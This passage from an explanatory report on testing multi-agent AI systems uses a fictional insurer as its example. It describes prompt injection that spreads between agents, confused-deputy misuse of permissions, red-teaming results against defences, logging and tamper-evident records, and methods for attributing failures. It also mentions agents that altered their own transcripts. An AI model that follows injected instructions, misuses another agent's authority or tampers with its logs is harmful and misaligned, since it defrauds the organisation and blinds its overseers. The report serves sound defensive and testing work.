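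About 21% of failures were silent, meaning they gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76% when a message arrived readable but missing part of its content. The second route mostly prevented the more visible failures, so silent ones made up 52% of the failures that remained, compared with about 18% in the other groups. An organisation that adds backup routes may therefore have far fewer failures overall but nearly as many silent ones.

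Different faults also need different protection. In a smaller experiment with 106 failures, Zhou and colleagues fixed 68% by resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates, and the other 32% by checking the evidence and fetching it again if something was missing. Neither method fixed any of the failures that the other did. Using both together did not help when the same fault affected every route to the evidence. The insurer should therefore run at least one test in which the claim amount is wrong everywhere, including in the copy the checker uses.

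### What an attacker controls

A test of attacks starts with a threat model, which describes what an attacker controls and wants. For a group of agents, it has to say who controls each input, agent and tool. The insurer's threat model might include these people:

| Who | What they control | What they might want |
|---|---|---|
| A policyholder | The claim form, attachments and emails | A payment they have no right to |
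| The plumbing firm | Its report, and the messages of any agent it runs | Approval of inflated bills |
| The supplier of an outside tool | The tool's description and results | Customer data |
| An employee with limited access | Questions to the agents | Records they can't open themselves |
| Someone who has taken over one agent | That agent's messages, memory and permissions | Use of the payment agent |

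The attacks an organisation can rule out depend on the governance tier. If it deploys every agent itself, it can usually start by assuming that outsiders control only data. Once other organisations' agents take part, an outsider may control whole agents. In an open environment, testers should include counterparts that are dishonest from their first message.

The usual attack on agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. It works because a model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. The attacker controlled some of the text that the agents read, but none of the agents. Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each, on three models from 2024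 and reported the highest success rate for each kind.

| Route of attack | Success with ordinary safety instructions | Success with four added defences |
|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 3.8% |
| Documents and tool results | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 3.4% |

The four defences were signed messages with a record of their origin, filters on everything that enters or leaves an agent, tool permissions limited to each agent's role, and a monitor that looks for unusual communication. Paul and Nandy report an overall fall from 31.2% to 4.2%, although the rates for the four routes average only about 3.2%. Most of the improvement on messages between agents came from signing. This is a little surprising, because a signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent that has taken in malicious instructions can still sign what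 it writes. The record of a message's origin may account for much of the improvement, and testers should check this separately by sending malicious messages with valid signatures.

### Instructions that pass between agents

An attacker who hides instructions in one document can influence agents that never read it. The agent that reads the document repeats the instructions in its own message, and the next agent trusts that message because it came from another agent in the group. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this agent cascading injection. The injected text spreads along the same paths as an ordinary error, but the attacker has written it so that agents will pass it on.

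*When Child Inherits* (2026) refers to experiments in which models resisted malicious instructions injected directly but complied when a peer agent made the same requests. Testing only how agents treat outsiders would miss this weakness, so testers should send each malicious request both from outside and through another agent.

Well-known security tests such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent mainly involve single agents, but several newer ones cover groups. *CASPIAN* (2026) describes one of these, TAMAS, as having 300 attack scenarios and 100 harmless ones. Without the harmless scenarios, a filter that blocked every message would get a perfect score. *MAS-Guard* (2026) combines four multi-agent tests in its evaluation, and the risks they cover include leaks of private information, unsafe delegation and the spread of instructions.

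Ready-made scenarios are usually short, so they can miss attacks that develop over days. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers, some acting as attackers, spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts, files and the ability to run commands. This kind of study can reveal problems nobody thought to include in a scenario, but it can't provide a reliable failure rate.

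### Using another agent's permissions

An attacker may not need to take over the agent that can do the damage. Suppose the insurer's document-reading agent has no access to the bank. A policyholder hides a request for payment in an invoice, the document-reading agent passes it on as part of the claim, and the payment agent pays it. Each agent has used only its own permissions, but the policyholder has received a payment that nobody authorised. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

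To test for this, the insurer can list what each kind of user may not do and try each forbidden action through every agent able to carry it out. The system fails the test if it refuses a request made directly by the user but grants the same request when another agent passes it on. The test of City Developments' staff assistant, described earlier, used restricted accounts to look for data leaks. In a group of agents, testers need to repeat that kind of check at every handoff.

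Limiting each agent to the tools its role requires is a sensible first defence. In Paul and Nandy's tests, it stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, but when it was the only defence, 31% of attacks through messages still succeeded. It also can't prevent the payment agent from paying the wrong person, because making payments is that agent's role.

Each handoff should therefore carry the identity of the original principal and the limits of the request, in a form that agents can't change. The software in front of the bank should check both before it allows a payment. *When Child Inherits* proposes a registry that controls which roles may use which resources. It also describes CaMeL, a system for single agents that tracks where data comes from and restricts what that data can influence. CaMeL achieved provable security on 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo.

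These defences apply least privilege and zero trust, two established principles that a NIST request for information in the Federal Register (2026) also mentions. Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions it needs, and zero trust means checking every request, even one from inside the system. The notice also mentions an instruction hierarchy, in which a model gives the developer's instructions priority over text it finds while working. This makes attacks less likely to succeed, but it still relies on the model's judgement.

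### Why a fixed list of attacks is not enough

A standard set of attacks can make an agent seem safer than it is. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, on agents built with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

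Repeated attempts raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks further, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so the agent must have been much harder to trick into some tasks than others. CAISI recommends reporting the rate for each task, because tricking an agent into sending a harmless email matters far less than tricking it into running a malicious program.

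Newer models resist such attacks better, but not completely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. In nearly all of the 41 scenarios, participants also had to hide the attack from the agent's user. They succeeded 8,648 times, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

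The rates can't be compared directly with CAISI's 81%, because they include every failed experiment by every participant. Participants also knew more about each agent's situation than most attackers would, although they had only one turn to succeed. Successes increased roughly in line with the number of attempts, which suggests that repeated attempts help an attacker. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 39% chance of at least one success.

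CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked each of the 13 models at least once. Attacks developed against the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. Testers with limited time should therefore develop their attacks on the most resistant model available. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition has held further rounds up to August 2026, and a separate challenge now targets agent software in actual use.

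Paul and Nandy refined some of their attacks against the system's safety instructions, but they used a fixed set of 50 attacks of each kind. Their 4.2% attack success rate may therefore be too low for an attacker who studies the four defences. They cite a review of 78 studies in which attackers who adapted succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. A report on an attack test should therefore state how many attempts the testers made, what they knew about the defences and whether they could change their approach after a failure.

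These competitions also tested agents one at a time. In a group, an attacker can choose which agent to attack first, and compromising one agent may be enough to reach the others.

### When a compromise spreads

How far an attack spreads depends on how many agents a compromised agent contacts and how often they accept its instructions. The average number of new agents that each one compromises is

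R = k × p,

where k is the number of other agents it contacts and p is the probability that each accepts. If each compromised agent contacts 4 others and each accepts with probability 0.2, R is 0.8. Each round of spread is then smaller than the last on average, and the attack tends to die out after reaching about 5 agents in total, including the first. With 20 contacts, R is 4. One compromised agent leads to 4 more, then 16, then 64, until the attack runs out of new agents to reach.

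A small test can therefore pass while the full system fails. In a sandbox with five agents, each agent can contact at most four others. With the same acceptance rate of 0.2, an attack would fail to spread beyond the first agent in about 41% of runs (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). With 20 contacts, it would fail in only about 1% of runs, even though the individual agents are the same. A tester who looked only at the small group might conclude that attacks stop spreading on their own.

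Testers can estimate the two numbers separately, without copying the whole system. They can measure the acceptance rate in many small tests with a harmless instruction, such as a request to add a certain word to the next message, and count the contacts from the system's design or from a pilot. Contacts through shared memory also count. If 50 agents read the same folder, an instruction saved there has 50 chances of being accepted, even if the agent that wrote it never sends a message.

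By the same calculation, a defence must keep the acceptance rate below 5% to hold R below 1 with 20 contacts. If Paul and Nandy's figures for messages between agents applied at every step of the spread, R with 20 contacts would fall from 6.2 without the added defences to 0.24 with all four. But with 100 contacts, R would be 1.2 even with all four defences, so it may also be necessary to limit which agents can message each other.

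The formula assumes that agents accept or reject instructions independently, which is doubtful when they are copies of one model. Suppose one attack in five takes over every copy it reaches and the rest always fail. The average acceptance rate is still 0.2, but a tester who tried three attacks picked at random would have about a 51% chance of seeing no spread. Trying many different attacks is therefore more informative than repeating a few, and the insurer should look at the worst result as well as the average.

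## What must be logged so that an outcome can be traced?

When a misread figure or a malicious instruction spreads through a group of agents, finding its source depends on what the system recorded at the time. The agents' own accounts of what happened are too unreliable to replace these records. The log must let someone trace an outcome back through every handoff to the original input and to the person who authorised the work.

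### The records of one wrong payment

Suppose a policyholder of the fictional insurer claims for a phone ruined by a leak, leaves the amount blank on the form and attaches a receipt for $385. The document-reading agent mistakes the 3 for an 8 and writes $885 in the claim file. The payment agent subtracts the $300 excess and pays $585, which is $500 too much. No claims officer sees the claim, because the payment is under the $1,000 limit.

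A useful record of the payment step might contain these fields:

| Field | Entry for this payment | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Run 7301 | Which records belong to this claim |
| Step and parent step | Step 6, which follows from step 5 | What led to the payment |
| Agent instance | Payment agent, copy 2 | Which of several identical copies acted |
| Model and prompt version | Exact model version, prompt version 14 | Whether a later test uses the same agent |
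| Input and output | Claim file version 4, with $885; decision to pay $585 | What the agent had in front of it and what it decided |
| Tool call and result | Transfer of $585; the bank's confirmation number | Whether the money moved |
| Permission used | Payments up to $1,000 without an officer | Whether the agent was allowed to pay |
| Principal | Head of claims | Who answers for the payment |
| Time | Start 10:42:07, end 10:42:09 | How to match the payment with outside records |

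The log should record the model version that answered, since a vendor may serve a request for a general model name with any of several dated versions. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard log fields for AI systems, has one field for the model requested and another for the model that responded. The log should also contain the exact text the model received, which can differ from the claim file if the harness shortened the file. The result of a tool call should come directly from the tool instead of the agent's report.

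Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, recommend marking an action's authority as unknown when the system has no information about it. If the log left that field empty, an investigator couldn't tell whether nobody authorised the action or the system failed to record the authorisation.

One record is rarely enough. To save time, suppose the insurer runs the document-reading and fraud-check agents in parallel. The wrong payment then leaves six linked records:

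| Step | Parent | Agent | What the record contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Intake | Form with no amount, receipt attached | What did the policyholder submit? |
| 2 | 1 | Orchestrator | Receipt sent to two agents, with instructions for each | What did each agent have to do? |
| 3 | 2 | Document reading | Image showing $385, output of $885 | Where did the wrong figure enter? |
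| 4 | 2 | Fraud check | Receipt compared with earlier claims, low risk score | Did this check cover the amount? |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | Orchestrator | Claim file version 4 passed to the payment agent | What information did the payment rest on? |
| 6 | 5 | Payment | $585 paid under the $1,000 rule | Why did no person see the claim? |

If step 3 were missing from the records, an investigator would find $885 in the claim file and might conclude that the policyholder had asked for it. If step 5 were missing, the investigator could not be sure which version of the file the payment agent used. The records also show that the payment agent calculated correctly from the figure it received.

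Logs tend to be weakest at recording how steps connect. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods usually capture the inputs, outputs and timing of individual steps, but capture reasoning, permissions and interactions between agents less consistently. A typical log might therefore record steps 3 and 6 well but contain nothing that connects them.

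### Why timestamps do not establish order

Sorting the records by time doesn't show which information each agent received. Suppose the document-reading agent finished at 10:41:30 and the fraud-check agent at 10:41:31. Someone reading the log in time order could conclude that the fraud-check agent saw the figure of $885 and accepted it, even though it was working in parallel and never received the figure.

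Clocks on different machines show different times. If the clock on the payment agent's machine is two seconds slow, the payment may appear in the logs before the handoff that caused it.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport dealt with this problem in a 1978 paper on distributed systems, *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. It defines a relation called "happened before", written a → b, which doesn't depend on clocks. The relation holds in three cases:

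- a and b occur in the same process, and a comes first.
- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message.
- There is a step c such that a → c and c → b.

If neither a → b nor b → a holds, the two steps are concurrent. In the insurance example, step 3 happened before step 5 and step 5 before step 6, so the misreading happened before the payment. Steps 3 and 4 are concurrent, so the fraud-check agent cannot have approved the wrong figure. An agent that makes several tool calls at once counts as several processes for this purpose.

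The relation shows only which steps could have influenced others, since an agent may receive a message and ignore it.

Lamport also proposed a simple counter. Each process adds one to its counter at every step and attaches the number to every message it sends. A process that receives a message sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own number and the number on the message. This guarantees that if a → b, then a has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't imply that a → b. If the document-reading agent takes five small steps while the fraud-check agent takes one, their numbers will differ even though neither influenced the other. The numbers can therefore be used to put a log into a consistent order, but they aren't enough to recover the links between events.

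Logged identifiers can link an outcome to the steps that led to it. Each message carries the run identifier and the identifier of the step that sent it, and the receiving agent's software records that step as a parent. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends building on W3C Trace Context, a web standard for passing such identifiers between services. The tracing tool from Seyedghorban and colleagues, which the previous section described as a way to inject faults, also puts these identifiers into a message when one agent sends it and restores them when another receives it. The tool logs the sender, the recipient and an identifier for the message itself. A send without a matching receipt then points to a lost message, and two receipts with the same message identifier point to a duplicate.

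An outcome's trail is most easily lost in shared memory, because an agent that reads a file doesn't receive a message from whoever wrote it. The storage system should therefore number each version of a file and store the identifier of the step that wrote it. When an agent reads the file, its record should include the version number. Without these records, investigators could not easily connect today's mistake to a false note that an agent left in a folder last week.

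### What OpenTelemetry covers

An organisation can take some of these fields from OpenTelemetry, which records each operation as a span and links the spans of a run into a trace. Each span has a start, an end and usually a parent. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI give the fields standard names, so different tools can read the same log.

The OpenTelemetry list covers an agent's identifier, name and version, the name of the workflow, the model's instructions, the messages it received and wrote, each tool call with its arguments and result, the documents it retrieved and the tokens it used. OpenTelemetry also defines standard names for operations such as creating an agent, calling one and running a tool. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions now include planning and memory operations. For the wrong payment, these fields would capture most of what happened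 in steps 3 and 6.

The listed fields would not show who authorised the payment, because none of them records the permission an agent used, the principal it acted for or a person's approval. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* attributes this to the intended audience of developers, who need to know which version of an agent ran when they are looking for a bug. An auditor needs to know who allowed the agent to act and within what limits.

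The omission of approvals matters especially for an insurer. If an officer approves a payment of $1,540, the log should link that approval to the exact amount, the recipient and the version of the claim file the officer saw. An entry that reads only "the officer approved claim 4417" would look the same if an agent had changed the amount afterwards.

The conventions are still changing. The project moved the AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had published no official release there by 21 August, according to Wang, whose company TrueFoundry sells software that uses the conventions. An organisation can still use them, but it should record which version it follows and add its own fields for permissions, principals and approvals.

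### Recording who authorised an action

To link an action to a person, the log has to identify the agent that took it. IMDA recommends giving every agent its own cryptographically verifiable identity, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and keeping all identities in a central register. The log should also show in what capacity the agent acted, since the same agent might work independently at some times and on behalf of a particular employee at others.

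Reid and colleagues describe three ways an organisation can identify the agent at fault but not the person responsible. Several principals may share one service account, an agent may serve many users without recording which user each task came from, or the identity system may not connect agents to their owners. If all copies of the insurer's payment agent used one bank login, the insurer could not tell them apart from the bank's records. Separate credentials for each copy would solve this and let the insurer cancel one copy's access without stopping the others.

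Authority should narrow at each handoff. An agent that delegates a task should pass on only the permissions that the task needs, and none that it doesn't have itself. For example, the head of claims might authorise the orchestrator to settle claims of up to $1,000 without an officer. The orchestrator would then let the document-reading agent read the attachments of one claim, and let the payment agent make one payment on that claim within the next hour. IMDA applies the same principle to people, who should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

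Each of these grants needs its own record, with an identifier, the grant it came from, the giver, the receiver, the limits and the expiry time. Software can then check whether any agent received more authority than the agent that delegated to it had.

Mishra and Sharad prove that these records are necessary even when a good trace shows which step caused which. Suppose a claims officer asks an agent to settle a claim while a marketing employee asks the same agent for a list of customers. The log shows six actions, including one that opened a customer's medical report. If nothing in the log ties actions to requests, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways to divide the six actions between the two requests so that each gets at least one. All 62 are compatible with the log, so no analysis of it can establish which request led the agent to open the report.

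In practice, the record of one request is often split across several traces. In simulations by Mishra and Sharad, the actions under one delegation were spread over a median of 35 unconnected trace fragments when agents read from several tools in parallel, and 55 when they often retried. A session identifier helps only a little, because a retry may start a new session and a new sub-agent may have its own. The system therefore has to attach the delegation's identifier to each action as it happens. Mishra and Sharad propose a minimum record containing a time, an event identifier, the delegation, the user, the agent, the tool and a standard name for the type of action, such as "read" or "share".

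With these fields, an investigator can find everything that any agent touched under one delegation, including agents that the first one created. Mishra and Sharad, who work at the log analysis company Splunk, estimate that such searches take 1 to 3 operations instead of 5 to 14. The records still don't show why an agent acted. If a malicious document tricks the agent into opening the medical report, the log will correctly link that action to the request the agent was working on, even though nobody wanted the report opened.

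Permissions also change while agents are working. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, notices days later that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start of the negotiation, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If the log contained only the current limit, the agent would appear to have ignored it. The log should record which version of the permission the agent relied on and when it last checked.

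### Protecting the log

An agent that can run commands on the machine where its log is stored may be able to change or delete the log, by accident or otherwise. Agents altered transcripts in a 2026 incident described in a later section. The system should therefore record at least part of the log somewhere the agents can't reach.

Mishra and Sharad use a gateway, a piece of software between the agents and their tools that records every call passing through it. The gateway fills in the facts it can establish itself, such as the authenticated user, the tool and the time. It treats any labels supplied by the agent as untrusted hints.

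A gateway records less context than software inside the agent's harness, which can also log the prompt and the plan. But software inside the harness can't record what happens elsewhere, such as when the agent starts a program that contacts a website directly. Wang and colleagues found only a few methods that combine both kinds of logging. The extra work seems worthwhile for actions with serious consequences, because a mismatch between the two logs warns that something may be wrong.

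The log should go into append-only storage, which accepts new records but doesn't let anyone edit old ones or delete them early. The agents' credentials should give them no access to it, and the engineers who maintain the agents shouldn't administer it.

A hash chain makes alterations visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different code. Each record's code depends on the record and on the code before it:

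hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁),

where rₙ is the nth record, hₙ is its code and H is the hash function. If someone later changes $885 to $385 in record 3, the code for record 3 no longer matches, and correcting it breaks the match at record 4.

An intruder who controls the storage could recalculate every code from record 3 onwards or cut off the end of the log. If the insurer regularly deposits the latest code with another company, it can detect any later change to records written before the deposit. With hourly deposits, up to an hour of recent records is still exposed.

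A hash chain can show that nobody has altered the records since the last deposit, but not that they were true when they were written. The document-reading agent's incorrect figure of $885 would pass this check. The chain also can't reveal an action that the system never recorded. Only a comparison with an independent source, such as the receipt or the bank's own statement, can expose these problems.

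### Volume, privacy and trade secrets

Recording who did what takes little space and adds little delay. In a small trial by Mishra and Sharad, the fields for this increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes and added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of tool calls, though they expect both figures to rise in large systems. If the insurer handles 20,000 claims a year and each produces 40 records of this size, a year's log takes up less than half a gigabyte.

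The content of messages takes far more storage space. Agents usually resend the whole history to the model at every step, so a log of complete inputs stores the same text repeatedly. If each step adds the same amount of new text, n steps produce n(n + 1)/2 units of logged input, compared with n units if the log stores each piece once. That is 13 times as much text for 25 steps and about 500 times as much for 1,000 steps. Storing each message once and recording which messages made up each input takes less space.

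At 25 model calls per claim and 80 kilobytes per input, the insurer would store about 40 gigabytes a year, or about 3 without the repetition. Neither is expensive for a company of that size. The contents are a harder problem because claims include addresses, bank details and medical reports, and a log that copies them all becomes a second customer database that would attract thieves. The log may also hold the insurer's fraud rules, which a fraudster could use to avoid detection. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes recording their content optional.

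Logging no content would protect privacy but make the wrong payment very hard to explain, because the decisive evidence is that the amount was $385 in the image and $885 in the output. Several partial remedies exist.

**Sampling** means keeping full content for only some runs. The system should select whole runs, because tracing an outcome requires every record in the chain. If it kept each record with an independent probability of 90%, all six records of the wrong payment would survive only 53% of the time. Choosing runs at the start is a poor way to catch failures. OpenTelemetry recommends having the operation, model, provider and server address available at that point, but nobody can tell from these which customer will complain. It is better to keep everything for a short time, then retain the runs with alerts, complaints or large payments and a random sample of the rest.

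**Redaction** removes or replaces sensitive details. Reid and colleagues describe a method for messages between organisations, in which agents work with placeholders such as "customer ID" and a separate program inserts the real values. In logs, the same method would let an investigator follow one customer through all six records without learning the customer's name, which someone with authority could look up if necessary. But automatic redaction may also remove details the investigator needs, such as the amount on a receipt.

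The tool from Seyedghorban and colleagues can store a short preview of a message and a hash of the whole message. Comparing the hashes at both ends shows whether the message changed on the way, but not what the text outside the preview said. A hash can still reveal the original content if there are few possibilities to try. For example, a century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so anyone can hash them all and find the one that matches. Using a secret key to compute the hash prevents this.

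With **sealed storage**, the full content is encrypted and people who don't operate the agents hold the keys. Opening a claim's records might require two people and a stated reason, and the log should record each opening. If each claim has its own key, the insurer can make that claim's content unreadable by destroying the key. The hash chain stays intact because it covers the encrypted text.

How long to keep the records depends on how late a problem can surface. The EU minimum of six months for high-risk systems would be too short if a policyholder disputed a payment after a year. The insurer could keep the links, permissions and amounts until the dispute period ends and delete most message content much sooner. But it would then have to explain some old payments without knowing exactly what the agents had read.

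### When the chain crosses organisations

Suppose the insurer's document-reading agent asks the plumbing firm's agent to confirm a repair bill and gets a wrong answer. The insurer's log contains the question and the answer, but whatever led to the answer is in the plumbing firm's log. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain.

Under federated governance, shared rules can repair much of the chain. Reid and colleagues recommend a common identity system that links each agent to a principal anyone can verify, and a shared log that shows any tampering. Each organisation signs the records of its own agents' actions with a cryptographic key. The signature prevents the plumbing firm from later denying that it made the record, but, like a hash chain, it doesn't prove that the recorded action happened.

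The firms could exchange only run identifiers, times and keyed hashes of their messages, and agree to disclose the content if there is a dispute. They also need to agree on what the fields mean. Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same structure can differ in meaning. For example, an "amount" might include the excess in one log and exclude it in another.

In an open environment, the insurer can't count on any of this. It can record exactly what crossed its boundary and what its own agents did next, but it shouldn't accept an unknown agent's run identifier or claim of authority as fact. The trace will often end at the boundary, and the insurer should consider this when deciding what its agents may do on the basis of such an agent's message. The problem also arises inside a company that buys agents from a vendor. IMDA suggests asking vendors for a separate identity token for each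 agent and for logs of tool calls and access, and restricting access to sensitive data if they can't provide them.

### Testing the log before deployment

Organisations often discover that a log is incomplete only when they need it. They can test the log in the sandbox by creating runs whose steps they already know, then trying to reconstruct those runs from the log alone.

The testers first need an independent record of what happened. In the insurer's case, the test bank, policy database and message system could each keep their own list of events. The testers then run a few hundred claims, many at the same time. These runs include the situations most likely to break the chain, such as retries, lost messages, an agent that restarts halfway through, a permission that changes during a run and a sub-agent that continues after its supervisor has stopped. If the testers inject faults with a tool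 that labels them in the trace, they should remove the labels before anyone tries to rebuild the run.

A program, or a person who didn't design the test, then reconstructs the runs. Mishra and Sharad measure success by recall, the share of a delegation's actions that the reconstruction links to it. The testers should also count actions linked to the wrong delegation, because a program that assigned every action to every delegation would have perfect recall.

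A high average capture rate can hide serious gaps in a log. If each run has 30 links, the log captures 99% of all links, and the missing ones are scattered at random, only about 74% of runs will be complete (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). If all the missing links came from retries instead, most runs would be complete, but investigators could not trace the runs in which something had gone wrong. The test report should therefore give the share of complete runs and list the missing links by type.

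Mishra and Sharad's gateway guarantees perfect recall for actions that pass through it, so their result doesn't show how many actions bypass it. An organisation has to measure this itself by comparing the gateway's log with the tools' own records. In the insurer's test, a payment that appears in the bank's list but not in the gateway's log would mean that an agent can reach the bank without going through the gateway.

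The testers should also try to tamper with the log. They can change an amount, delete a record from the middle, remove the last ten records and add a false one, using the access that an agent or an ordinary engineer would have. Either the storage should block each change or the next check of the hash chain should detect it.

For payments and other serious actions, the insurer could require a complete chain of records from the money back to the original claim and a named principal. By the same calculation as for other failures, 300 independent payments without a broken chain would support the conclusion that fewer than 1% are untraceable. The testers should repeat the test whenever someone adds an agent, changes a tool or updates the logging software, because any of these can break a link without affecting how the agents handle claims.

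## How reliably can the cause of a failure be found in the logs?

Language models can often find the agent that caused a failure, but they are much worse at finding the exact step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) compared eight methods on failed runs of multi-agent systems. The best method identified the right agent in 72% of cases and the right step in 53%. In the longest logs, with 33 to 130 steps, it found the right step only 17% of the time. These results are accurate enough to show an investigator where to start reading, but not to decide automatically who is liable for a mistake.

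Failure attribution means identifying the agent and step that caused a failure. It was easy for the wrong payment in the previous section because the run had only six steps, the log contained both the receipt for $385 and the agent's output of $885, and one mistake explained the result. Attribution is harder when the log is incomplete, which better logging can help with. It is also harder, and better logging doesn't help, when a long log contains early mistakes that look harmless or when several reasonable actions combine badly and no single step is decisive.

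### The first benchmark and its labels

Most studies of failure attribution use Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, which attempted research questions and web tasks. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, and people designed the one system used in the other 58. Experts read each log and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In the first tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

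These scores depend on how the experts define the decisive step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. Under this definition, if a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, that agent's step is the decisive one.

Suppose the insurer had told the orchestrator to compare every amount with the receipt. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive step in the wrong payment would still be step 3, where the document-reading agent misread the receipt. Under the other definition, it would be step 5, where the orchestrator passed on the figure without checking it. Both answers are reasonable, but a benchmark that accepts only one counts the other as an error.

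### When the log is incomplete

The Who&When logs show what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues found that, as a result, even a developer can't reliably identify the cause of the failure in at least 21% of the cases. An agent that gives a strange answer may have made a mistake, or it may have followed a strange instruction that the log doesn't show.

Researchers collected 220 failures from three agent systems and recorded the agents' inputs, prompts and tool results as well as their outputs. To measure how missing log data affects the search for a failure's cause, they gave the same attribution method either the full record or only part of it.

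| What the log contains | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Leaving agents' inputs out of the logs has the greatest effect on the search for the step that caused the failure, which is a good reason to log the exact text each agent received. But even with the full record, the method missed the right step 70% of the time.

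### Searching a complete log

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and ask it to name the agent and the step that caused the failure. Another is to show the model one step at a time and stop when it finds the decisive mistake. In a binary search, the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step is left. A log of 64 steps needs six decisions. If each is right 90% of the time, the search finds the right step only 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

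Later methods follow the dependencies between steps. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, describe one that works in four stages:

1. A model works out how the task should go, without seeing what the agents did along the way, and then marks suspicious steps in the log.
2. It labels the links between those steps. A later step may build on a mistake, correct it, introduce a new one or have nothing to do with it.
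3. It discards steps whose effects never reached the result, and asks of each remaining candidate whether correcting it would have been enough.
4. It compares the chosen step with its neighbours, in case one of them is a better answer.

In the wrong-payment case, the orchestrator's handoff and the final transfer both contain the wrong figure, and the links would show that both got it from the document-reading agent. In stage 3, however, the model only estimates what would have happened, because nobody reruns the system.

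FALAT found the step that caused the failure in 46.0% of the runs with algorithm-built teams and 29.1% of those with the human-designed system. The runs with algorithm-built teams had at most ten steps, which probably explains much of the difference.

DeFA also follows dependencies, and splits long logs into segments. While a model studies one segment in detail, it sees summaries of the others. In one Who&When case, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it, and the team counted five shared films instead of six. DeFA linked the table, the faulty comparison and the final count, and correctly chose the comparison. Deng and colleagues tested all their methods with several models. With GLM-5.2, the scores on Who&When included these:

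| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

The links between steps seem to matter a lot to DeFA's accuracy. When Deng and colleagues removed them from its final decision but kept the same candidate steps, its accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. But an investigator willing to read three steps on either side of the suggested one gains little from DeFA, because reading the whole log at once gets almost as close.

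No simple method is best in every test. Binary search found more of the steps that caused failures than reading the whole log did in tests by Deng and colleagues, but in tests by Chen and colleagues it found only 12.9% of them, compared with 28.1% for reading the whole log. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that picking out unusual steps before a language model reads the log made six existing methods more accurate, by 11.2% in identifying the responsible agent and 7.7% in identifying the step.

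Finding out what kind of mistake an agent made is harder still. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of error types and checks each one against the whole log. The model looks for the agent responsible only if the log supports an error type. This should help with mistakes that are visible only across several agents' messages. On Who&When, the best F1 score for naming both the agent and the error type was very low, at about 7 out of 100. F1 combines the share of a method's answers that are right with the share of actual errors it finds, so this score can't be compared directly with the accuracy figures for FALAT and DeFA.

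Long logs are a problem for all these methods. For *TRAIL* (2025), people marked the errors in 148 long traces, many from software engineering and web research. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested at the time, scored 11%. Newer models would presumably do better, but DeFA's 17% on the longest Who&When logs suggests the problem remains.

Scores are much higher when researchers create the error themselves and so know the cause. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then injecting one error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps only errors that turned success into failure, so its labels don't depend on an expert's opinion. DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of a set of 300 text cases from the benchmark.

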